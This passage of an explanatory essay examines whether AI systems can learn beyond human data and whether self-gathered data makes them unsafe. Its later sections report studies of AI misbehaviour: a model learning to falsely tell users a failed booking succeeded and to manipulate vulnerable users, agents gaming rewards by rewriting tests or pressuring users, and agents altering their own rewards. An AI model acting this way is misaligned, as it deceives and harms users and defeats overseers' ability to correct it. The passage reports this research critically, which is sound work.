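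Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's prediction error falls during training, and the area between the error curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much structure the network has absorbed. They also use a slower, more rigorous method, in which they train a second model on the output of the first. This method tends to give lower values, but the two estimates rise and fall together across most of the datasets they tried.

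They used the measure to explain three apparent paradoxes, in which theorems about learners with unlimited computing power seem to contradict practice. In one, a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input, according to classical theory, yet synthetic data can improve a model and mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms.

To test this, the researchers trained models on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and at every step a fixed rule updated each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. Rule 30 produced results that looked random, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, the models kept improving with more computing power, and epiplexity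 was high. All three rules are equally short and take equal effort to run, but only rule 54 produced much for a limited learner to find.

Another paradox is that language models predict English better forwards than backwards, although in classical theory the total information in a pair of things is the same whichever comes first. The researchers wrote out chess games with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the final position from the moves is mechanical, but guessing the moves from the final position probably takes a better grasp of the game. The position-first data were harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them was about as good at chess puzzles as the other model and much better at judging which side was ahead.

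The last paradox is close to the claim that a model cannot surpass the people it imitates. The best a model can do in training is match the process that produced its data, so it seems unable to learn anything that this process did not use. Finzi and colleagues quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name, a model has to solve the case, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and then written the clues.

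The researchers built a simple version of this. A program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow another, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. Each model received part of the table and had to predict the sequence. To predict well, it had to use that part and estimate the rest from the symbols so far. The models learned to do both, although the program that produced the data never estimated anything. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about prediction, at least on a small scale.

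In a related test, researchers hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 row, and the computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The models behaved as though they were trying every combination of values for those cells, which would mean 1,024 combinations for ten hidden cells and over a million for twenty. As with the list of primes, training may reward an ability that no model can learn with a practical amount of computing power.

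On real data, text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. Finzi and colleagues think this helps explain why training on text prepares models for a wide range of tasks. They also re-examined a method of choosing training data that had improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's test results, and found that it picked data with higher epiplexity. These are only a few comparisons, and the researchers stress that a model may extract a lot of structure that is useless for a given task.

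How much a calculation adds also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a model that can learn a lot about market crises from simulated prices. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices may collapse, because the code already explains them.

In this theory, too, data limit what a model can learn. Once a model has extracted the structure a dataset offers, it needs more data to learn more. With unlimited computing power, the structure a model can extract from D tokens is estimated to grow in proportion to D^(1−β), where β describes how quickly prediction error falls as training data increase. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would provide about five times as much structure.

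### Skill without new facts

The chess experiment shows that a model which only imitates people can be more skilled than the best of them. Its skill is still limited, because voting can only produce moves that the players already favour.

The case against a ceiling on discovery is more theoretical. Brahe's records contained a law that he did not know, so a model's discoveries need not be limited to what the people who recorded its data understood. A model predicts better when it finds such laws, and the epiplexity experiments show that small models can learn methods that the source of their data never used. The experiments do not show that a model trained only to predict human text will make an important scientific discovery.

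None of these arguments shows that a model can learn a fact nobody recorded. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several models trained only on historical text, using descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The descriptions became harder to predict around each model's cutoff date and remained harder for later events. More computation would not supply the missing information, just as it could not reveal who won the unrecorded game in the café.

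## The view that AI systems should gather their own data

A system that could send messages might ask the two café players which of them won. Some researchers think AI systems should get most of their data this way, by acting in the world and learning from what happens. The best-known statement of this view is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short paper from April 2025. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

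### The limits of imitation

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people has given AI systems a wide range of abilities, from writing poetry to summarising legal documents, but they think imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong model. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs also lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing data cannot capture them.

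Silver and Sutton give no measurements for their claim that useful data is running out. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues is roughly consistent with it, but covers all usable public text, while Silver and Sutton mean the smaller amount that could still improve a strong model. Their claim that breakthroughs lie beyond existing data is right about discoveries that need new observations, but it is too broad, since Brahe's records contained a law that nobody had noticed.

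Silver and Sutton also doubt that ordinary synthetic data will be enough, because a model soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating examples. The data has to improve as the model does. Data from experience can improve this way, just as a stronger chess player reaches positions a weaker one never sees. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

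### Streams, grounded actions and grounded rewards

Most chatbots work in short episodes, and little carries over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal, to have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. A health agent could follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet through a wearable device and change its advice as trends appeared. It could also recommend something that does no good this week, or even a little harm, if that leads to better health next year.

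Grounded actions affect the world directly, whereas a chatbot only produces text for someone to read. An agent might run code, use a computer through the same screen and keyboard as a person, point a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. It would also receive observations from the systems it acts on, such as error messages or sensor readings.

Grounded rewards, which measure what happens after a model's answer is acted on, matter most for the data ceiling. Usually a human rater judges the answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they think it limits performance because a model cannot learn a better strategy that raters fail to recognize as better. An expert can prejudge a cake recipe by reading it, but the grounded reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake. Human opinions can therefore count as grounded rewards. Exam results,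 heart rates and the measured strength of a new material can too.

An agent that maximised only one of these numbers would be hard to direct towards what its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could turn the user's goal into a reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning from measurements. The paper offers this as one possible approach and includes no experiment to test it.

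Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find ways of reasoning that are more efficient than human language. They argue that a model that imitates human thought may copy its mistakes. One trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by testing them. An agent could do the same by using a world model to predict the consequences of its actions and correcting that model whenever a prediction is wrong.

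### Silver and Sutton on safety

Silver and Sutton say that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals by itself gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and one that moves away from human data and human reasoning may be harder to understand. They also expect some people to lose their jobs.

On the other hand, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or a pandemic changes how people live, and it could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. People could also correct a badly chosen reward a little at a time. Silver and Sutton refer to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system maximises paperclip production until it has used up the Earth's resources. In their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before then. They compare this to the way people revise each other's goals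 when someone games the system, and they admit that it guarantees nothing. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes that their approach would keep such agents safe.)

Their last point is that physical experience takes time. Nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, so the need for real trials may slow down AI self-improvement. But this limit does not apply to experience gained inside a computer, such as the 100 million proofs AlphaProof produced without physical experiments.

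### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic example of a system that made its own data. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games, starting with a neural network whose parameters were random. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these numbers to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero played both sides until the game ended, and the rules determined the result. Training then moved the network's probabilities closer to the choices the search had made, and its estimates closer to the actual results. This improved the search too, so the next games were stronger.

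When AlphaZero played chess against itself, the rules determined who won, regardless of what its network had predicted. If the network overrated an attack that sacrifices a rook, both sides might share the mistake. But if the attack failed, the side that tried it would tend to lose, and training would lower the network's estimate. A model that only imitates amateur games has no such correction, because it gets as much credit for predicting a blunder as for predicting a good move.

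In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who are investors in Silver's new company, compare two of AlphaZero's predecessors using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. They put AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, at about 3,700, and AlphaGo Zero, which used none, at over 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points higher than an opponent should win more than 99.9% of their games. Huang and Lin credit the increase to dropping human data and relying on self-play, but AlphaGo Zero also had a newer network design, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

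According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. They acknowledge that systems like it never moved from simulators, where success is precisely defined, to open-ended real-world problems. Language models could handle a much wider range of tasks, so most researchers switched to them. Silver and Sutton want to combine that range with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

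### Absolute Zero

Running a computer program can check an answer much as the rules of chess can, and for far more kinds of problem. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used such checks to train language models on exercises the models wrote themselves. A single model proposes and solves coding tasks, and software that runs Python code checks both the tasks and the solutions.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. In deduction tasks, the model gets the program and the 3 and must predict the 7. In abduction tasks, it gets the program and the 7 and must find an input that would produce it. In induction tasks, it gets a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

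To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. The system rejects the program if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages, or produces different outputs when run twice. Otherwise, Python's output completes the task. For an induction task, the model starts with an existing program and writes new inputs and a description, and Python supplies the outputs.

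The model then attempts the task several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the task is

1 − r, if r is between 0 and 1

0, if r is exactly 0 or 1.

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for writing a task that it solves in two out of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that it solves in six. It gets nothing for a task it always or never solves, so it learns to write tasks near the limit of its ability. When it attempts a task, it gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role (writing or solving) and type of task, then adjusts the model's parameters. Valid tasks go into a store from which the model draws its next examples.

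Zhao and colleagues applied the method to six starting models and measured the results with three standard coding tests and six mathematics tests. The table shows five of the six models. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
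| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points higher than the best previous model of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The lead is narrow, since two of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, and one more correct answer on either would raise the overall score by almost 0.3 points. Several models trained on mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, at up to 45.8. On Llama, the method raised scores less than an existing method that used problems supplied by people.

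The improvement in mathematics is more impressive, because the model practised only on programs. Absolute Zero raised its mathematics score by 15.2 points, while two other models with the same starting point, trained on 22,000 human-selected coding problems, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

Learning to write good tasks improved the model's performance only slightly. When the researchers trained the standard 7B model only to solve tasks, not to write them, its overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing it earlier tasks as examples. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising on a wide variety of tasks with reliable answers.

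The "zero data" in the paper's claims refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned English, mathematics and Python in pretraining, mostly from what people had written. People also designed the three kinds of task, the instructions and the rewards. The researchers supplied one example program, which simply returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it. What a model inherits from pretraining made a large difference. Among the coder models, the larger ones gained more, and the 7B coder model overtook the standard one in mathematics even though it had started 3.6 points behind. (The Llama version also produced some worrying reasoning, and the researchers say that such systems still need oversight.)

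### What an outside check adds

Return to the model that has learned only that the prize is in the left half of the row, which leaves four boxes and 2 bits of uncertainty. Now suppose it can open a box. The first box it opens has a 1 in 4 chance of containing the prize. If it does, the model gains 2 bits. If it is empty, three boxes remain, and the model gains log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. On average, this single yes-or-no test provides

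¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Three tests are always enough, because if three boxes are empty the prize must be in the fourth.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, generalise this. They add an outside signal S to the inequality for self-training. With P and P′ again standing for the model's parameters before and after a round of training, the result is

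I(X;P′) ≤ I(X;P) + I(X;S|P).

The last term is the information that the signal gives about X beyond what the model already had. It is 0.81 bits for the first box. Without an outside signal, it is zero, and the inequality reduces to the one for a closed loop. Random guessing is still useful in an open loop because it supplies candidates, but the signal is needed to separate the good ones from the bad.

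The signal must also stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer what a user wanted in a reply, such as brevity, and then decide whether the reply provided it. They repeatedly retrained the judge on its own verdicts on the same replies. It accepted fewer replies each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round of criticism looked reasonable by itself, so nobody could have detected the problem from inside the loop.

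A fixed judge can be unreliable and still work. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements. All 16 scorings agreed for only 24% of the replies, but a model trained with this judge still improved on new kinds of task. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but consistent errors add up. The researchers saw this when they trained another judge on correct answers that all came from one family of models and incorrect answers that all came from another. The first family wrote longer answers, and the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness.

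Li and colleagues think models learn especially efficiently from simple right-or-wrong signals. Suppose a theorem has 1,000 acceptable proofs. If a model's attempts succeed half the time, finding out whether one is valid provides 1 bit of information, all of it relevant. To reproduce the proof in a textbook, the model needs about 10 more bits to pick it out from the 1,000, and these do not make it any better at proving theorems. This helps explain why practice with a verifier often carries over to new problems better than imitation does. But a model that cannot yet prove the theorem would learn far more from the textbook proof than from a hundred rejections.

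The theory applies better to the boxes than to Absolute Zero. Reasoning alone cannot reveal what is in a closed box. But a program and the rules of Python together determine the program's output, so running it would give no new information to a model that had learned the rules perfectly. It would only save the model a long and error-prone calculation. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that synthetic data improves a model *only* if an outside signal adds information. The voting method of Wang and colleagues, for example, improved mathematics scores without any outside check on the answers.

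### Model collapse

The main objection to training on self-generated data is model collapse. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly strange output. Given a passage about medieval architecture, a model several generations into the series produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

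Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this happens when each generation's data replaces the previous data. If developers keep the original data and add the synthetic data to it, the damage stays limited. To see why, imagine estimating people's average height from 1,000 measurements, then generating 1,000 artificial heights around that estimate, calculating a new average from those, and so on. Each new sample adds a random error. Let v be the average squared error of the first estimate. If each sample replaces the last and the spread of heights stays the same, the average squared error after n generations is nv, which grows without limit. If the samples accumulate, the second is only half of the pool and adds v/4, the third is a third of the pool and adds v/9, and so on. The total is

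v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65v.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for a simple statistical model. But accumulation only prevents a decline. Adding more artificial heights will never make the estimate better, on average, than the one from the original 1,000 people, so improving it would require measuring more people.

By 2026, researchers had moved from asking whether collapse is inevitable to asking what prevents it. Li and colleagues still expect it in a closed loop, but they say the effect is strongest when synthetic data replaces real data and that an outside signal can allow continued improvement. Zenil's condition on the share of authentic data is another proposed way to prevent collapse. However, an outside check does not guarantee success. The model in Wang and colleagues' 15-round run had one and still declined.

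Model collapse is a weaker objection to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because their agents would keep receiving new information from the world. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

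### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to go further than AlphaProof or Absolute Zero by using no human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the company's first funding round, say its system will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitating people. They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics, and then go beyond them.

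Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sovereign AI, a UK government fund, is one of its investors. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to provide its computing power, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three of the six "cofounders" Silver brought in had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and one of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. Huang and Lin's evidence for the approach comes from Silver's earlier work on Go, and they cite no results from Ineffable's own system.

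Starting without human data is much harder outside games. A system can't learn from a reward until it has earned that reward at least once. Two chess programs that move at random will sometimes stumble into checkmate, so AlphaZero had wins and losses to learn from at the start. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a working Python program, and Absolute Zero gives no credit for a task that the model never solves. Absolute Zero avoided this problem by starting with pretrained models. Ineffable's system would need a world with very easy early tasks that lead gradually to harder ones, and people would probably have to design much of that world.

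## The view that gathering its own data makes a system unsafe

Most people who hold this view accept that a system can become more capable by gathering its own data. They worry about how it will behave after many rounds of training that nobody fully supervised. Small preferences could unintentionally grow from round to round. The system could also raise its score by changing the people it serves, or learn to pursue something its developers never wanted.

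### Improving the data or the algorithm

A developer can improve an AI system by changing its training data or its training algorithm, which includes the network's design and the rule that adjusts its parameters. In the research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, Pope, Dudney and Engeler (2023) consider what might happen as AI systems take over this work. They imagine systems that run experiments to fill gaps in their own abilities, perhaps with many copies working in parallel, and then train themselves or their successors on the results. They tentatively judge that improvement through data is riskier than improvement through algorithms, for three reasons.

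One argument is that data affects what a model does more directly than algorithms do. Pope and colleagues think most changes to algorithms so far have been "value neutral". A new network design may help a model pick up patterns in its input but is unlikely to make it hostile to users, whereas different training texts easily could. They think human values similarly change over generations mainly because culture changes, while the brain stays much the same.

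AI systems were also closer to taking over the data work. In 2023, language models were far from human level at AI research, but they could already match people at many simple tasks, such as sorting and rewriting text. Several research groups were using models to improve the models' own training data.

New algorithms seem unlikely to break the methods that make models behave well. Pope and colleagues give the example of Hyena, a proposed replacement for attention (the part of a transformer that relates the words in a passage to one another). Developers could probably still train a Hyena model with human feedback, although they might have to spend a few tedious weeks adjusting the settings.

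### Small biases over many rounds

Suppose a model filters its training data by removing texts it judges factually implausible. If it is slightly biased against some group of people, it will remove slightly more of the texts favourable to them. Its successor learns from what remains, so it is more biased and filters the next dataset more harshly. Pope and colleagues call this bias amplification.

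The effect can be large even if the filter never gets worse. Suppose it keeps 55% of texts of one kind and 45% of another, and each new model writes the two kinds in the proportions it learned. Every round multiplies the ratio between them by 55/45, or about 1.22. From an even start, ten rounds give a ratio of

(55/45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4,

so about 88% of the texts are now of the first kind. After one round the figure is only 55%, which someone reading a sample of the data could easily miss. If the filter does get worse, the change is much faster. Suppose that from the second round on, it keeps each kind in proportion to that kind's current share of the data. The first kind then reaches 96% after five rounds.

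The same feedback loop can strengthen any mild leaning, including a factual belief, a political attitude or a taste in writing. A model that treats one style as high quality will use it when it tries to write well. If raters reward the result, the next version will use the style even more. Pope and colleagues suggest this may be why an early version of ChatGPT wrote nearly all its poems in one style.

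Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general case. Image generators such as Midjourney typically offer a user four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB consists of pictures that users picked this way, and developers can train new models on it. Let r(x) stand for how appealing users find picture x. If users choose from a large number of candidates, retraining on their choices changes the probability of x from p(x) to

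p(x) · e^r(x) / (the average of e^r over the model's output).

In the filtering example, r differs by about 0.2 between the two kinds of text, since e^0.2 is about 1.22. Over many rounds, the model's output narrows to the most appealing pictures that the first model could produce. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of this are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model. Users' choices therefore train the model more strongly towards their taste each round, though they only wanted a nice picture. In an experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image model retrained on selections like these produced more and more aeroplanes, which the selection favoured.

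Mixing in data that the system did not select limits the effect. In the filtering example, the favoured kind settles at about 55% if half of each round's training data comes from the original even mixture, and at about 79% if only a tenth does. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit for their model. Developers can therefore keep this sort of drift small if they have plenty of suitable outside data, but this is harder for a system meant to go far beyond human data.

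These calculations assume that people's tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes move a little towards the model's average output in every round. They cite evidence that this happens, including a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions. In their model, if no outside data enters, any kind of output that starts with a large enough lead will eventually take over. If a song generator begins with mostly slow songs and its listeners already like them, it could end up producing only slow songs, and its listeners could come to want only those.

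With enough outside data, the model and its users reach the same stable outcome wherever they start. Wei and colleagues' guarantee of this seems to require a lot of outside data. It relies on a bound on how much users' selections can magnify a difference between two models. That bound is never below 6, which suggests that selected data must make up less than a sixth of each round's training data for the guarantee to hold. This is a worst case, and real systems might be stable with much less outside data.

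Outside checks can also correct errors of fact. If a system wrongly predicts that an alloy melts at 900 degrees, it can heat a sample and train on the result. But no measurement will show that a preference for cheerful prose or for one side of a political dispute is wrong. Learning from experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would therefore correct much of what a system gets wrong about physics but might leave its political biases unchanged.

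### Changes in meaning and values

People can control language models with words because pretraining on human text ties words to their usual meanings, so a request for code that sorts a list produces code that does so. Pope and colleagues worry about semantic drift, in which further training loosens this tie. They cite a case in which reinforcement learning made a model's final answers to mathematics problems more accurate while its written reasoning contained more mistakes. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training does nothing to keep the intermediate steps meaningful.

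Several rounds of self-training could make this worse. The model would train on less of the human text that gave its words their meaning, and small errors could build up. People would find it harder to give useful feedback or to work out why the model made a decision. A proof checker would not detect the problem, because it checks only the formal proof and not the English explanation beside it.

Pope and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4's descriptions matched pictures it drew with keyboard characters. It could draw a simple smiley face but often failed at anything harder. When the original request was still in the conversation, GPT-4 described its failed drawing as if it matched the request, but without the request it called the drawing an abstract geometric shape. A model could similarly describe its code as secure only because someone had asked for secure code. GPT-4's mistake did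 not result from self-training, so it shows why such drift would matter but is not evidence that it happens.

Value drift is a gradual change in what a system favours. Developers mostly train a model to respond well in a single conversation. Pope and colleagues distinguish this from staying in line with people's preferences over many rounds of learning, which ordinary training does not reward. They compare the problem to a known weakness of language models. A model trained on human text has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes, so one odd sentence makes another more likely, and a long output can degenerate into repetitive nonsense. Repeated self-training could go wrong in the same way, with each version following reasonably from one that was already slightly worse.

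A related problem is that a model can forget old skills while it learns new ones. Developers partly prevent this by mixing some of the old training data into the new. Pope and colleagues describe research in which replaying only 1% of the old data preserved nearly all of a model's performance on earlier tasks. But test scores on old tasks are weak evidence of a model's values, and if the model chooses which old data to keep, its choices can be biased too.

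People can also measure drift. Pope and colleagues plan to collect conversations from a model before and after training, sort them into groups by content, and have another model label each group. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the newer model, training has probably made the model more favourable to geese. This method could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. It could also mislead, because the newer model might also have produced most of the texts in a group of negative statements about geese. Pope and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no results.

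Comparing each version only with the one before it could still miss slow drift. In the filtering example, the favoured kind never gains more than five percentage points in a round. Researchers would need to keep the original model and compare every later version with it.

### Making people easier to predict

No system in these examples of drift tries to influence the data. Pope and colleagues also worry that future systems may understand that their output becomes training data, and use this to steer what they become. But a system can exploit its influence over the data without understanding anything about its training.

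Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news service that judges its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by learning more about its users, but also if its users become more predictable, for example because people with varied tastes leave, or because the rest see one kind of story until they want little else. Such a shift can also be good, as when an alarm that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

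Krueger and colleagues studied when training leads a system to exploit such an opportunity. They call the incentive hidden if the system never learns to use the opportunity, and revealed if it would learn to, given enough capacity and training. To tell the two apart, they built problems so simple that a system would almost certainly exploit any incentive its training revealed.

In one example, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its error is the squared distance from the true values. It should always predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction raises its average error in the current round by at least 0.25 but makes the other number trivial to predict in the next.

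In the other problem, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by ½ but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the training algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect.

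Agents trained by ordinary methods, without a second layer of selection, almost always behaved as intended on both problems. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, without changing the task or the measure of success. This method trains many copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Agents trained this way often cooperated when they were not meant to, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that had recently cooperated tended to have higher scores when the best were selected, so their habits spread.

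This can also happen without a second layer of selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous choice, so it tended to be cooperating again when it received the higher reward from having cooperated earlier. Q-learning then credited that reward to the current choice.

The researchers then simulated a news service. Showing users a story raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top story. Population-based training with 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. These changes were larger than under ordinary training only when the recommenders were more than 60% accurate,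 and smaller below that. This suggests that only fairly capable systems learn to exploit the opportunity. Because Krueger and colleagues built the recommenders' influence on users into the simulation, the experiment cannot show how strong that influence is in a real news service.

They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any changes one learner made would benefit another. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple problems but did not work in the news simulation.

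A system that gathers its own data has similar opportunities. A chess model that chose its own opponents and was rewarded for predicting the results could seek out players who always lose. Absolute Zero avoids a version of this problem by not rewarding the model for writing tasks it always solves. A rule like that is harder to write when the data comes from people.

Language models can learn to exploit people's reactions too, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users gave it poor ratings if it mentioned the error. It learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they should travel. In another, it acted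 as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rated such replies highly. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them and still gave the others appropriate advice.

The researchers had written hints of gullibility into those users' background information, which probably made the users easier to identify, and another language model supplied the ratings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often real users would provoke this behaviour. But the attempted remedies had worrying results. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's performance on safety tests but hardly reduced its harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out the bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

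### Rewards and learned goals

Silver and Sutton hope that regular feedback from users will correct a badly chosen reward. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents that learn from experience will become very capable, but argues that relying on this feedback would not make them safe.

One problem is specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can replace the tests with code that always reports success.

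Byrnes applies this to Silver and Sutton's fitness agent. The agent could fasten the user's step counter to a paint shaker or drug the user to make them sleep more. A powerful enough agent could force the user to exercise. If the user's satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent can increase its reward by pressuring the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes adds that adjusting the mix of measurements will not help if a capable agent can find a harmful way to maximise every combination.

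The other problem is goal misgeneralization. An agent can learn a goal that fits the rewards it has received so far but produces unintended behavior in a new situation. Many reinforcement learning agents choose between plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The actual reward corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though the drug would strongly activate their brain's reward system. Some people with addictions change their own rewards to suit their goals by taking medicines that make alcohol unpleasant or block the effect of opioids. This is good for them, but a developer could not easily control an AI system that changed its own rewards.

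An agent that keeps learning has some protection against this. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that whatever such an agent tries immediately becomes part of its experience, so the reward can correct most wrong generalizations. The exceptions are irreversible actions, such as building another AI system or permanently changing its own reward, and cases where the agent deliberately avoids the experience that would correct it, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug.

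Continual learning also adds its own risk. As the agent discovers new options and new ways of thinking about its surroundings, it may become different from the agent its developers tested, even if the tested agent had good intentions.

Byrnes exempts the chatbots of 2025 from this argument. A language model gets most of its behaviour by imitating human text, and people who write kindly are usually not hiding a plan to hurt someone, so he accepts a chatbot's good behaviour as some evidence about its character. An agent that learns entirely from rewards does not imitate people, and he expects it to be indifferent to their welfare unless the reward makes caring about them valuable in itself. He thinks that such a reward probably exists, since human brains seem to have something like it, but that nobody yet knows how to write one. If he is right, Ineffable Intelligence's plan to use no human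 data would give up an important source of safety as well as knowledge.

### When developers can no longer fix the failures

Reinforcement learning has produced impressive systems despite these problems. Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If it misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward or the environment, and train it again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a while, long enough to produce very profitable systems.

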